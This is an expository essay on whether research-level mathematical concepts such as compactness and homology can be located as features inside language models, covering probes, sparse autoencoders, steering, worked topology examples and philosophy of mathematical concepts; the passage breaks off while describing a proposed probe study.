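# Whether research-level mathematical concepts can be localized as features in language models

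## What would it mean to locate a mathematical concept in a language model?

Interpretability research tries to explain the behavior of trained neural networks by studying their internal workings. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work treats a concept as having a location inside the model. On this view, a pattern in the model's internal numbers represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or French, and a researcher with the right tool can find the pattern, measure it and change it. It is much less clear whether this view holds for concepts of advanced mathematics such as compactness, homology or proof by induction. A model that writes correct proofs about compact spaces must in some sense have the concept of compactness. But it may have the concept only in the sense that it reasons correctly over the length of a proof, with no internal pattern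 that represents compactness on its own.

In 2026 the question came to concern research mathematics as well as toy problems. In May OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved Paul Erdős's long-standing belief about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the aid of Claude, Anthropic's model, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and he released it as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics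 library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof and anticipated work to explain the proof's new ideas. Colleagues of Alpöge soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines, but as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, a 265-page account of the ideas for human readers was still incomplete in late November.

Mathematicians can be confident that a model's proof is right without knowing which ideas make it work. Present methods also do not settle whether the model had those ideas in a form that anyone could find. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, observes that no systematic mathematical theory yet describes how large networks form internal concepts, that existing tools reveal only fragments, and that outsiders have limited access to the strongest models. Finding a direction for compactness in the model's activations would not explain a proof that uses compactness,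 but it would be a start.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, using information from that position and earlier ones. In the phrase "a compact space", for example, the vector at "space" can come to encode that the space is compact. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and call its value at one layer for one token an activation. In a large model, an activation has thousands of entries. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's output, and it generates all its text this way, including proofs, one token at a time.

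A single entry of an activation seldom means anything a person would recognise. Researchers usually assume that meaning lies in directions. A direction is a fixed unit vector d in the space of activations, and the dot product x · d measures how far an activation x extends along it. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in French" or "this space is compact", which, under this assumption, the model represents by how far x extends along some d. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as extending to varying degrees along thousands of directions at once, many of which training has linked to properties that help the model predict text.

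The idea that features are directions owes much to word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Such analogies often fail, however. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors reached 75 per cent accuracy on them in one test but less than 30 per cent in a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, appears false, since some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute because a counterexample shows only that one particular feature is not a direction. The survey proposes a narrower claim that can be tested, namely that a linear rule recovers a given feature in a given model, layer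 and body of text with an error below a stated tolerance. By that standard, "does the model represent compactness as a direction?" cannot be answered until the model, layer, text and tolerance are specified.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs far more features than that. In superposition, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works because only a few features are active at any one moment. Text about homology rarely activates the features for cookery, so an overlap between the two does little harm. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that if features are sparse enough, a single layer can store exponentially many of them relative to its number of neurons, and later layers can still read each one easily. Lack of room is therefore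 no reason to doubt that a model has a direction for a concept as specialised as homology, but the result does not show which features a trained model actually contains.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as sentences about compact spaces and sentences about non-compact spaces, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive for activations x from one group and negative for those from the other. If the rule then sorts new sentences correctly, the activations hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The result can depend heavily on how the labels are defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75 per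 cent accurate, but when researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy reached 99 per cent at a middle layer. The activations had encoded the board position in terms of whose stones they were rather than their colour. A probe for a mathematical concept can likewise fail because its labels don't match how the model encodes the concept. It can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept, so probes need controls.

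A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a separate network that takes one activation x, turns it into a list z of latent values, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder is the upper line. Each row of the matrix W_enc gives one score, b_enc shifts it, and ReLU replaces negative scores by zero. The decoder, in the lower line, multiplies each column of W_dec by the matching latent value and adds the columns up, so that each column is one latent's own direction in activation space. An SAE has many more latents than x has entries. Training lowers the loss

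L = ‖x − x_hat‖² + α‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the other term, the sum of the latent values times a constant α, makes every active latent cost something. Without that cost, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an SAE could reconstruct its input and disentangle nothing. If α is too large, information goes missing. Somewhere between the two, researchers hope, the SAE accounts for each activation by a handful of latents and those latents match the model's features.

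Researchers name latents after the SAE has been trained. The simplest method that Shu and colleagues describe is to collect the passages on which a latent is most active and summarise what they have in common. A latent "for compactness" is therefore one whose top passages seemed to somebody to be about compactness. It may not correspond to anything the model itself represents, and there are several known ways in which SAEs can fail to capture what the model represents.

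Probes and SAEs leave the model unchanged, whereas an intervention changes an activation while the model is running, and the remaining layers compute from the changed value. Ablation removes a direction from the activation, and steering adds a multiple of it. The evidence is the resulting difference in the output. The best-known case is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). When they increased its value, the model wrote more about the bridge.

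### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries and the model had three features to store: compactness, finiteness and cooking. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so they overlap. Suppose also that an SAE has found the three directions exactly and that its offsets, b_enc and b_dec, are both zero. The model processes a sentence about a finite subcover of a compact space, and the activation at one token is x = (2.6, 0.8).

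| Latent | Encoder row | Direction (decoder column) | Score for x | Latent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 | 2 |
| Finiteness | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Cookery | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.08 − 0.48 = −2.56 | 0 |

The decoder gives 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is x. The squared error is zero and the sparsity penalty is 3α. The encoder row for compactness differs from the direction for compactness because it has to subtract three quarters of the second entry to cancel what finiteness added to the first. For this reason, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses one vector for how the model stores a feature and another for how a later step reads it.

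Ablating compactness means subtracting its contribution from the vector: (2.6, 0.8) − 2 · (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder then returns 0 for compactness and still returns 1 for finiteness. Steering could add 3 · (1, 0) to this result, which gives (3.6, 0.8) and a compactness value of 3.

Many experimenters have no SAE and instead remove everything along the direction by computing x − (x · d)d. Here that gives (0, 0.8). This removes too much, because 0.6 of the first entry belonged to finiteness. The remaining vector has a component of only 0.64 along the finiteness direction, when it should be 1. If the model then makes a mistake in an argument about finite subcovers, we can't tell whether the cause was losing the target concept or losing part of finiteness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that changing one direction leaves the others untouched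 only when the directions are orthogonal, and that in practice they are rarely perfectly orthogonal.

The same numbers show why superposition needs sparsity. Suppose a text is about both compactness and cookery, each at strength 1. The activation is (1, 0) + (−0.8, −0.6) = (0.2, −0.6), and the encoder returns 0.65 for compactness and 0.2 for cookery, when both should be 1. Superposition therefore works only if such texts are rare.

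### Four claims in one sentence

The claim that a model "has a feature for compactness" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that the concept is readable, meaning that a probe or similar tool can recover it from activations. A stronger claim is that the concept is isolated, meaning that one direction, or a small set of them, represents it and little else. The claim may also mean that the model uses the representation, so that changing it changes the model's conclusions about compact spaces. Finally, it may mean that the representation is general, so that it works across the concept's definitions, its notations and the proofs that involve it. People tend to establish one of these and write as if they had established all four.

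A probe can detect a concept without isolating it. A probe trained to distinguish sentences about compact spaces from sentences in cookbooks will very likely score near 100 per cent, but it may well have found a direction for mathematics in general. Harder contrasts help, such as compact spaces against spaces that are merely bounded, but the probe's weights may still draw on dozens of directions that the model also uses for other things. An isolated concept can occupy more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, which requires two. Showing that the direction for compactness is nearly orthogonal to the directions for neighbouring concepts is not enough to establish isolation, because even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions, as Lee and colleagues note.

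Suppose next that an SAE yields a latent that is active only on the topological sense of "compact". This isolates the concept, at least on the texts tested, but the latent may only indicate that the word has occurred. If a researcher ablates it, the model might still extract finite subcovers as before, because later layers use information from elsewhere in the activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation (how the input produces the activation) and its use (how the activation affects the output). Probing provides evidence about formation but cannot by itself establish use.

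Steering along the Golden Gate Bridge latent changed what the model talked about. For a mathematical concept, the test of whether a model uses a direction should be stricter, because a direction that makes the model mention compact spaces more often might represent only the topic. The test should check whether removing the direction stops the model from inferring that a continuous real-valued function on a compact space attains a maximum, and whether adding it makes the model draw that inference about a space where nothing in the text supports it.

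A representation could pass that test and still not be general. It might drive the right inferences in English textbook prose about open covers, but have no effect when the same hypothesis is stated in terms of convergent subsequences, in French, or in Lean code. In that case, the model would contain several local mechanisms, linked only by mathematicians' use of the word "compact" for all of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions that directions can drift between languages and between layers, so this is a real concern. Lee and colleagues tie every claim to one body of text. Generality in effect requires a claim to hold across different bodies of text involving the same concept.

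Localization in the strong sense needs all four, but they do not form a strict hierarchy. A model might use compactness reliably, in every notation, without having an isolated representation of it. We would expect this if having a concept consists in a pattern of inference. This possibility makes negative results hard to interpret. A search that isolates nothing supports the inferential view only to the extent that the search would have found a direction if one existed.

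### What research-level concepts add

Homology is very different from Othello stones, bridges and weekdays, so findings about those concepts may not carry over to it. The label "research-level" is also slightly misleading, because students meet induction and compactness years before they do research. These concepts are hard for interpretability more because they rarely occur in text, and because of how they function when they do, than because their definitions are difficult.

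A concept's rarity in the training text may affect how a model represents it. Lee and colleagues report experiments on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map could take the activation for a subject to the activation for a related object when the two often occurred together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. For pairs that seldom occurred together, such as companies and their chief executives, the linear form tended not to appear. Earlier work had found the same contrast between these relations even though the model had learned both well. These relations are facts about named things, not mathematics, but if the pattern holds more widely, a model could be quite competent with a rare concept without representing it in the form that probes and SAEs are built to detect. Mathematical vocabulary adds to the difficulty because "homology" is rare and has a different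 meaning in biology, while "compact" is common but mostly used in non-mathematical senses, as in descriptions of cars and cameras.

Advanced concepts tend to have several equivalent definitions, which may share few words. A researcher who labels activations by one definition may get a tool that detects a style of exposition instead of the concept.

The length of research-level arguments is another difficulty. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a post on its attempts at ten research-level problems, that such problems require end-to-end arguments in specialised domains. A basic SAE takes the activation of only one token at a time. But a proof may assume in its first line that a space is compact and use that assumption forty lines later to pick the smallest of finitely many radii, without repeating the word "compact". If the concept is present at that step, it is because the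 step depends on compactness. Anyone looking for it there would first need to specify what makes the choice of radius a use of compactness.

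## What makes compactness or homology the concept it is?

Compactness lets a proof discard all but finitely many of a set of positive radii and then pick the smallest. Without it, the proof could be left with an infinite set, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which may have no smallest member. A mathematician recognises this step as a use of compactness even when the word doesn't appear, but it is hard to say whether she relies on a definition or on a broader grasp of what compactness does in proofs. Philosophers disagree about which of the two makes up the concept. Compactness and homology are useful test cases because each has several very different definitions.

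### Compactness and its definitions

An open cover of a space is a collection of open sets that together contain every point. A space is compact if every open cover has a finite subcover, meaning that finitely many of those sets already contain every point. The open interval (0, 1) is not compact. The intervals (1/n, 1), for n = 2, 3, 4, ..., cover it, but any finite number of them miss some points near 0.

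A space is sequentially compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval (0, 1) is not sequentially compact, because every subsequence of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... converges to 0, which is not in the interval. In a metric space, where any two points have a distance between them, compactness can also be defined as being complete and totally bounded. A space is complete if every Cauchy sequence (one whose terms eventually all lie as close together as you like) has a limit in the space. It is totally bounded if, for any radius r, finitely many balls of radius r cover it. The interval (0, 1) is totally bounded but not complete.

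In metric spaces these definitions agree, and the proof runs in a circle:

- Suppose every open cover has a finite subcover. The balls of radius r form an open cover, so finitely many of them suffice and the space is totally bounded. If a Cauchy sequence had no limit, every point would have a ball around it containing only finitely many terms. Finitely many such balls would cover the space, which leaves no room for the rest of the sequence. So the space is complete.
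- Suppose the space is complete and totally bounded, and take any sequence. Cover the space with finitely many balls of radius 1 and keep one that holds infinitely many terms. Do the same inside it with radius 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. One term from each stage gives a Cauchy subsequence, and completeness supplies its limit.
- Suppose the space is sequentially compact, and take an open cover. Some radius r is so small that every ball of radius r fits inside a single set of the cover. If not, then for each n there is a ball of radius 1/n, centred at some x_n, that fits inside none of them. A subsequence of the centres converges to a point x, which lies in some set U of the cover, and the later balls fit inside U after all. Finitely many balls of radius r cover the space, since otherwise one could go on choosing points at least r apart for ever, and that sequence would have no convergent subsequence.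 One set of the cover for each ball gives the finite subcover.

The argument uses distance throughout, and in spaces without a distance, neither definition implies the other. *A pedagogical history of compactness* (Raman-Sundström, 2010) gives a counterexample in each direction.

The space of countable ordinals is sequentially compact but not compact. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2, ... come ω, ω + 1, .... An ordinal is countable if it has countably many predecessors. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so every sequence has a subsequence that never decreases. In this space, that subsequence converges to its least upper bound, which is also countable. But for each countable ordinal α, the ordinals below α form an open set. These sets cover the space, but the union of any finite number of them is just the largest one, which is not the whole space,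 so there is no finite subcover.

The product of copies of the two-point space {0, 1}, one for each real number x between 0 and 1, is compact but not sequentially compact. It is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which states that any product of compact spaces is compact. A point of the product is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each x, and a sequence of functions converges when its values converge at every x. Let f_n(x) be the nth binary digit of x. For any subsequence, some x has digits that alternate between 0 and 1 at the chosen places, so the subsequence does not converge at that x. Raman-Sundström uses this sequence in the larger space of functions from [0, 1] to itself, but two-point factors are enough because the functions in the sequence take only the values 0 and 1.

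### Choosing a definition by its theorems

Mathematicians now define compactness by open covers, but Maurice Fréchet used a different definition when he introduced the word in 1904. He wanted to generalise Karl Weierstrass's theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval attains a maximum. According to Raman-Sundström, he liked intuitive definitions, and he began with nested sets: if each of a sequence of non-empty closed sets lies inside the one before, some point belongs to all of them. The real line is not compact by this definition, because the half-lines [n, ∞) have no point in common. He then gave a more useful version in terms of limit points. He had hoped to cover very general spaces but ended up working mostly in those with a distance. Late in life, Fréchet could no longer remember why he had chosen the word. Arthur Schönflies had disliked it and proposed German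 ones meaning "without gaps" or "closable".

Felix Hausdorff's 1914 definition of compactness, which requires every infinite subset to have a limit point, remained standard through the 1920s. Pavel Alexandroff and Pavel Urysohn formulated the open-cover definition for general topological spaces, and according to Raman-Sundström it became standard because it was more general and easier to apply. Tychonoff's theorem illustrates the difference. A two-point space is both compact and sequentially compact, but the product above is compact without being sequentially compact, so under a sequential definition the theorem would fail for large products. The theorem was therefore a reason to choose the open-cover definition, whereas a textbook states the definition first and then proves the theorem.

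The older idea of defining compactness through sequences also came back, with nets in place of sequences. Nets, which E. H. Moore and H. L. Smith invented, are like sequences except that their index set may be uncountable. A space is compact exactly when every net in it has a convergent subnet. In the space of countable ordinals, every sequence has a convergent subsequence, but the net that runs through all the ordinals in order has no convergent subnet, so the space is not compact. The historical record fits both the gradual discovery of a single notion that Fréchet had glimpsed and a series of different notions, one of which proved most fruitful. Either way, no single definition can have guided the search, because mathematicians were judging the definitions by something else.

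Imre Lakatos made this pattern the subject of *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom that first appeared in 1963 and 1964. The class discusses Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, for the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some pupils save the formula by denying that a picture frame is a real polyhedron. A better response is to find the step at which the proof fails. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible with a picture frame. The polyhedra for which this step works then form a new concept, derived from the proof. The example is a problem for the view that a definition fixed the concept of a polyhedron at the start, since the pupils revise the definition while apparently arguing about the same thing. It doesn't show that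 a concept is nothing more than its role in proofs.

### Homology of the circle, twice

The picture frame differs from the cube in having a hole, and homology is the standard way of counting holes. It assigns a series of groups, H_0, H_1, H_2 and so on, to a space. As *An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis* explains, H_0 represents the connected pieces of the space, H_1 its loops and H_2 its cavities. The calculation is simplest when the only coefficients are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The groups are then vector spaces, and their dimensions are the numbers of holes.

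Draw the circle as a triangle with vertices a, b, c and edges ab, bc, ca, and leave the inside empty. A 0-chain is a sum of vertices and a 1-chain is a sum of edges. Both kinds of chain form spaces of dimension 3, called C_0 and C_1. The boundary map ∂ sends each edge to the sum of its end-points:

∂(ab) = a + b, ∂(bc) = b + c, ∂(ca) = c + a

A 1-chain x·ab + y·bc + z·ca therefore has the boundary

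(x + z)a + (x + y)b + (y + z)c

This is zero only if x = y = z, so the 1-chains without boundary are the multiples of ab + bc + ca, which goes once round the triangle. H_1 consists of these chains, with any that bound a two-dimensional piece counted as zero. The triangle has no two-dimensional pieces, so H_1 has dimension 1, corresponding to the circle's one loop. H_0 consists of the 0-chains, with boundaries counted as zero. The boundaries form a space of dimension 3 − 1 = 2, so H_0 has dimension 3 − 2 = 1, corresponding to the circle's one piece.

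Another description of the circle has a single vertex v and a single edge e that starts and ends at v. Here ∂(e) = v + v = 0. C_0 and C_1 each have dimension 1, no nonzero element of C_0 is a boundary, and e is the loop, so H_0 and H_1 again each have dimension 1.

Singular homology can be defined without a drawing. *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* defines singular chains as sums of continuous maps into the space from a point, an interval, a triangle and so on, including maps that send a whole triangle to one point.

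| Description of the circle | Dimension of C_0 | Dimension of C_1 | Dimension of H_0 | Dimension of H_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One vertex, one edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular chains | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Homology also explains Euler's formula and its exception. V − E + F always equals dim H_0 − dim H_1 + dim H_2. For the surface of a cube this is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and for the surface of a frame, which has two independent loops, it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

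### What the axioms fix

By the 1940s topologists had several constructions of homology, and in 1945 Samuel Eilenberg and Norman Steenrod published axioms for what they had in common. A homology theory assigns groups H_k(X, A) to a space X with a subspace A, roughly by ignoring whatever happens inside A, and it writes H_k(X) when A is empty. It also turns each continuous map between spaces into a map between their groups, in a way that respects composition. Four further conditions do most of the work:

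- Homotopy: if one map deforms continuously into another, both give the same map on homology.
- Exactness: in the sequence ... → H_k(A) → H_k(X) → H_k(X, A) → H_(k−1)(A) → ..., the elements that each map sends to zero are precisely the ones that the previous map produces.
- Excision: removing a piece that lies well inside A from both X and A does not change H_k(X, A).
- Dimension: a single point has no homology except in dimension 0, where it gives the coefficients.

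These rules are enough to compute the homology of the circle without mentioning a chain. Let I be a closed interval and E its two end-points. The interval shrinks to a point, so H_1(I) = 0 and H_0(I) has dimension 1, while H_0(E) has dimension 2. Exactness gives

0 → H_1(I, E) → H_0(E) → H_0(I)

The last map sends both end-points to the same element, so it sends a one-dimensional subspace to zero, and H_1(I, E) has dimension 1. Gluing the end-points together turns the interval into a circle S with a marked point p. Excision and homotopy give H_1(S, p) = H_1(I, E). The point p adds nothing in dimension 1, so H_1(S) also has dimension 1.

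*On Computability and Triviality of Well Groups* notes that all homology theories that satisfy the axioms and use the same coefficients are naturally equivalent on simplicial complexes, which are spaces built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues. The same paper warns that singular homology can be misleading on "wild" spaces. A standard example is the Warsaw circle, which consists of the graph of sin(1/x), the vertical segment where its wiggles pile up, and an arc that closes the figure. Singular homology detects no loop in it, because no path can get through the wiggles. Čech homology, which approximates the space by finer and finer covers, does detect one. With coefficients 0 and 1, both theories satisfy the axioms on compact spaces.

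Weakening the axioms also allows rival theories. *Conley-Morse-Forman theory for generalized combinatorial multivector fields on finite topological spaces* deals with finite objects that have both a singular homology and a Lefschetz homology. Both have exact sequences and a property like excision, but they need not agree. In Lefschetz homology, for example, a single edge without its endpoints is a one-dimensional cell with no boundary, so only H_1 is non-zero. In singular homology, the same edge is a one-point space, so only H_0 is non-zero. The dimension axiom rules out the Lefschetz answer. Whether "homology" names one concept here or two depends on which axioms one regards as essential, and the mathematics alone doesn't settle that.

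### Thurston's ways of understanding

Equivalent definitions can differ in how people think with them. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston lists seven ways to understand the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, an instantaneous speed, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, the best linear approximation near a point, and what one sees under increasingly powerful microscopes. A later entry, number 37, describes the derivative in terms of a Lagrangian section of a cotangent bundle. Thurston presents these as ways of thinking rather than rival definitions, and says the differences "start to evaporate" once someone writes the ideas out formally.

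The differences between these ways of thinking matter, however, even though they disappear in a formal definition. Someone who thinks of the derivative as the best linear approximation can see how to extend it to functions of several variables, where there is no single tangent line whose slope could be the derivative. Thurston also writes that specialists reading a paper recognise certain patterns of formulas as a roundabout way of expressing an idea, and often find the formal set-up redundant once they have seen the idea. If he is right, an expert's grasp of a concept includes much that its formal definition leaves out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he was describing the understanding a teacher might want to instil in students. But that understanding is still a fair candidate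 for the concept.

### Structuralism

The singular chains and the triangle's chains give the same homology of the circle, and it would be odd to ask which of them is really its homology. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, asked that kind of question about numbers by imagining two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn which sets the numbers are. Both start with 1 as the set whose only member is the empty set. For Ernie, the next number after x is the set containing x and all the members of x. For Johnny, it is the set containing x alone. Both can count and prove everything in arithmetic, but Ernie's 17 has seventeen members and Johnny's has one. They disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17, and nobody can settle the dispute.

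Benacerraf's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both accounts yield all the truths of arithmetic and explain how people count.
2. They identify 3 with different sets, and 3 cannot be two different sets.
3. Nothing about numbers or their use favours one account over the other.
4. Therefore 3 is neither set. By the same reasoning it is no other particular object, and all that matters about it is its place in the sequence of numbers.

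The last step is doubtful, because having no reason to choose between two candidates doesn't show that neither is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes a more relaxed view, probably common among mathematicians, on which one picks any suitable system of sets and uses it as the numbers. People who hold this view still agree with Benacerraf that the choice makes no difference to arithmetic.

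Later structuralists disagree about what a structure is. Michael Resnik treats numbers as positions in patterns, without claiming that the patterns are objects in their own right. Stewart Shapiro holds that structures are objects and exist whether or not anything occupies their positions. He compares a position to an office that different sets can hold and that can also be discussed apart from whatever holds it. Steve Awodey prefers category theory, which describes mathematical objects through the structure-preserving maps between them and treats isomorphic objects as the same.

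Compactness does not fit Resnik's and Shapiro's picture very neatly. Their accounts apply primarily to theories such as arithmetic, whose axioms have only one model up to isomorphism. The axioms for groups and for topological spaces have many different models. A closed interval and a sphere are both compact but have different topologies, so compactness can't be a position in a structure as 3 is. It is structural in a looser sense, because any space with the same topology as a compact space is also compact. Homology fits better on simplicial complexes, where the axioms determine it up to natural equivalence and the various chain groups correspond to Ernie's and Johnny's sets. The axioms don't determine homology uniquely on wild spaces.

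The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes concept structuralism, the view that mathematics is about concepts and what follows from their axioms, and does not need objects. This view is close to a theory of meaning that philosophers of language had developed for different reasons.

### Meaning as inferential role

Inferential role semantics identifies the meaning of an expression with its part in reasoning. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, two opponents of the view, trace its motivation to an old puzzle. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, yet somebody can deny that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without contradicting herself. In metric spaces "compact" and "complete and totally bounded" are a similar pair: they apply to exactly the same spaces, and a student may not yet know it. The argument for the view can be put like this:

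1. Two expressions can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning.
2. The difference lies in the inferences that people make with them.
3. Somebody who makes the right inferences to and from an expression understands it.
4. Therefore the meaning of an expression is its inferential role.

In the 1950s, Wilfrid Sellars argued that these inferences go beyond formal logic. The step from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" is good because of what "west" and "east" mean. Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea into a general theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and a concept has both circumstances that entitle a speaker to apply it and consequences of applying it. For example, a speaker who shows that a set of real numbers is closed and bounded is entitled to call it compact. Calling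 it compact then commits the speaker to the claim that every continuous real-valued function on the set attains a maximum.

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) gives the idea a psychological form. It separates narrow meaning, which is in the head and helps explain what people do, from wide meaning, which also depends on what their words refer to. Two teenagers on duplicate planets may share every thought about "Michael Jackson" in the narrow sense while referring to different men. Such cases count against premise 3 for names and for words like "water", because correct inference alone does not determine what they refer to. They count much less against it for "compact", since it is hard to describe two people who reason identically about compact spaces but mean different things by the word. Inferential role semantics is therefore more plausible for mathematics than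 for most of language.

### The objection from holism

The standard objection is that the theory has no good place to stop. If some inferences belong to the meaning of a word, which ones? Fodor and Lepore set out the reasoning in two premises:

1. An expression's inferential relations at least partly constitute its meaning.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that constitute the meaning from those that do not.
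3. Therefore all of them constitute it.

This conclusion is called holism, and its consequences are hard to accept. A topologist who knows Tychonoff's theorem and a student who has never heard of it make different inferences with "compact", so under holism they mean different things by the word and cannot disagree about a compact space. Proving a new theorem about compact spaces would also change the meaning of "compact", so the theorem would no longer answer the question that prompted it. Fodor and Lepore concede that the argument for holism is a slippery slope and that such arguments are notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions.

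They add their own argument, that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, but its inferential role apparently need not depend on the roles of its parts. If you believe that brown cows are dangerous, you infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", though neither "brown" nor "cow" alone supports the inference. Similarly, in mathematics, "compact Hausdorff space" supports the inference to "normal space", though some compact spaces are not normal and neither are some Hausdorff spaces. (In a Hausdorff space two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, and in a normal space two disjoint closed sets do.) Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, replies that the role of a single word can include conditional inferences. The role of "cow" would include "dangerous if brown", and that of "compact" would include "normal if Hausdorff". This answers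 the point about phrases but, as Block acknowledges, does not resolve the question of holism.

One way out of holism is to give some inferences a special status, and definitions are the obvious candidates. Block mentions this option but doubts that traditional truths of meaning would suffice for ordinary words. Knowing that cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies doesn't tell us how cats differ from dogs. Mathematical definitions do much better, since the open-cover definition separates compact spaces from all others, but we still have to decide what counts besides the definition. If nothing else counts, a student who learned compactness in metric spaces through sequences has a different concept from one who learned it through covers, and their teacher needs a theorem to connect the two. If everything that follows from the definition counts, every theorem about compactness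 is part of its meaning, which is holism again.

One compromise would be to say that a loose core of inferences makes a concept what it is. An examiner would say that a student who thinks (0, 1) is compact has not grasped compactness, but would not say this of a student who has never met Tychonoff's theorem. Fodor and Lepore object that nobody has any idea how to make "similar in meaning" precise. This is a fair objection to a finished theory, but mathematicians teach and examine each other without such a theory.

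Brandom's notion of commitment suggests a different reply. Anyone who accepts the open-cover definition is committed to its consequences, whether or not she has worked them out. The student is then as committed to Tychonoff's theorem as the topologist is, so the two can share a concept even though they make different inferences. The drawback is that what goes on in their heads no longer determines which concept they have.

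Jerry Fodor rejected inferential roles altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* calls his alternative informational atomism. On this view a concept has no inner structure, and "dog" means dog because of a lawful connection between dogs and the word or thought. This avoids holism but is awkward for mathematics, since a compact space, unlike a dog, cannot cause anyone to think of it.

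### From concepts to storage

Structuralism is a view about mathematical objects, so even if it is true, it does not by itself imply anything about how a person or a network stores a concept. The number 3 could have no nature beyond its place among the numbers and still have a representation in a single location. Number words illustrate this. Benacerraf suggested that counting needs only a sequence of words, which we use like a ruler to measure sets. Any other sequence with the right structure would do as well, and each word has its significance only through its place in the sequence. Yet "three" is still a single word that one can find on a page, erase or replace. Inferring from structuralism that a concept cannot have a location requires a further premise, such as that a representation must have the same structure as what it represents. Number words are a counterexample to that premise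 in its general form.

Inferential role semantics is more closely tied to psychology, especially in Block's version, which requires a theory of meaning to fit with an account of how brains grasp meanings. But Block (1993) grants that a holistic inferential role semantics does not by itself explain how people represent word meanings and combine them into sentence meanings, which takes a separate psychological theory. An inferential role is a pattern across many inferences, and whether a single direction in a network's activations could carry one depends on how the network makes those inferences.

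## Can probes read mathematical concepts from activations?

The claim that a concept can be read from a model's activations is the easiest part of localization to test, usually with a linear probe. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a probe for compactness, homology or any comparable concept in a language model. The nearest evidence comes from small networks that learn group operations and from the Jacobian lens, a method that reads words out of a model's activations. Describing a probe study of compactness is easier than interpreting a good score from one.

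### A probe for compactness

A researcher would start with passages that each describe one space, such as "the points in the plane with x² + y² ≤ 1" or "the points in the plane with x² + y² < 1". She labels a passage 1 if the space is compact and 0 if it is not, so the first example, which includes the edge of the disc, gets 1 and the second gets 0. She runs the language model on every passage and saves the activation at the last token, since by then the model has processed the whole description. For each layer, she fits a linear probe, 1/(1 + e^−(w · x + b)), to predict the label from the activation x. She fits the weights on one set of passages, chooses the layer on a second, and measures accuracy on a third that she has not used before.

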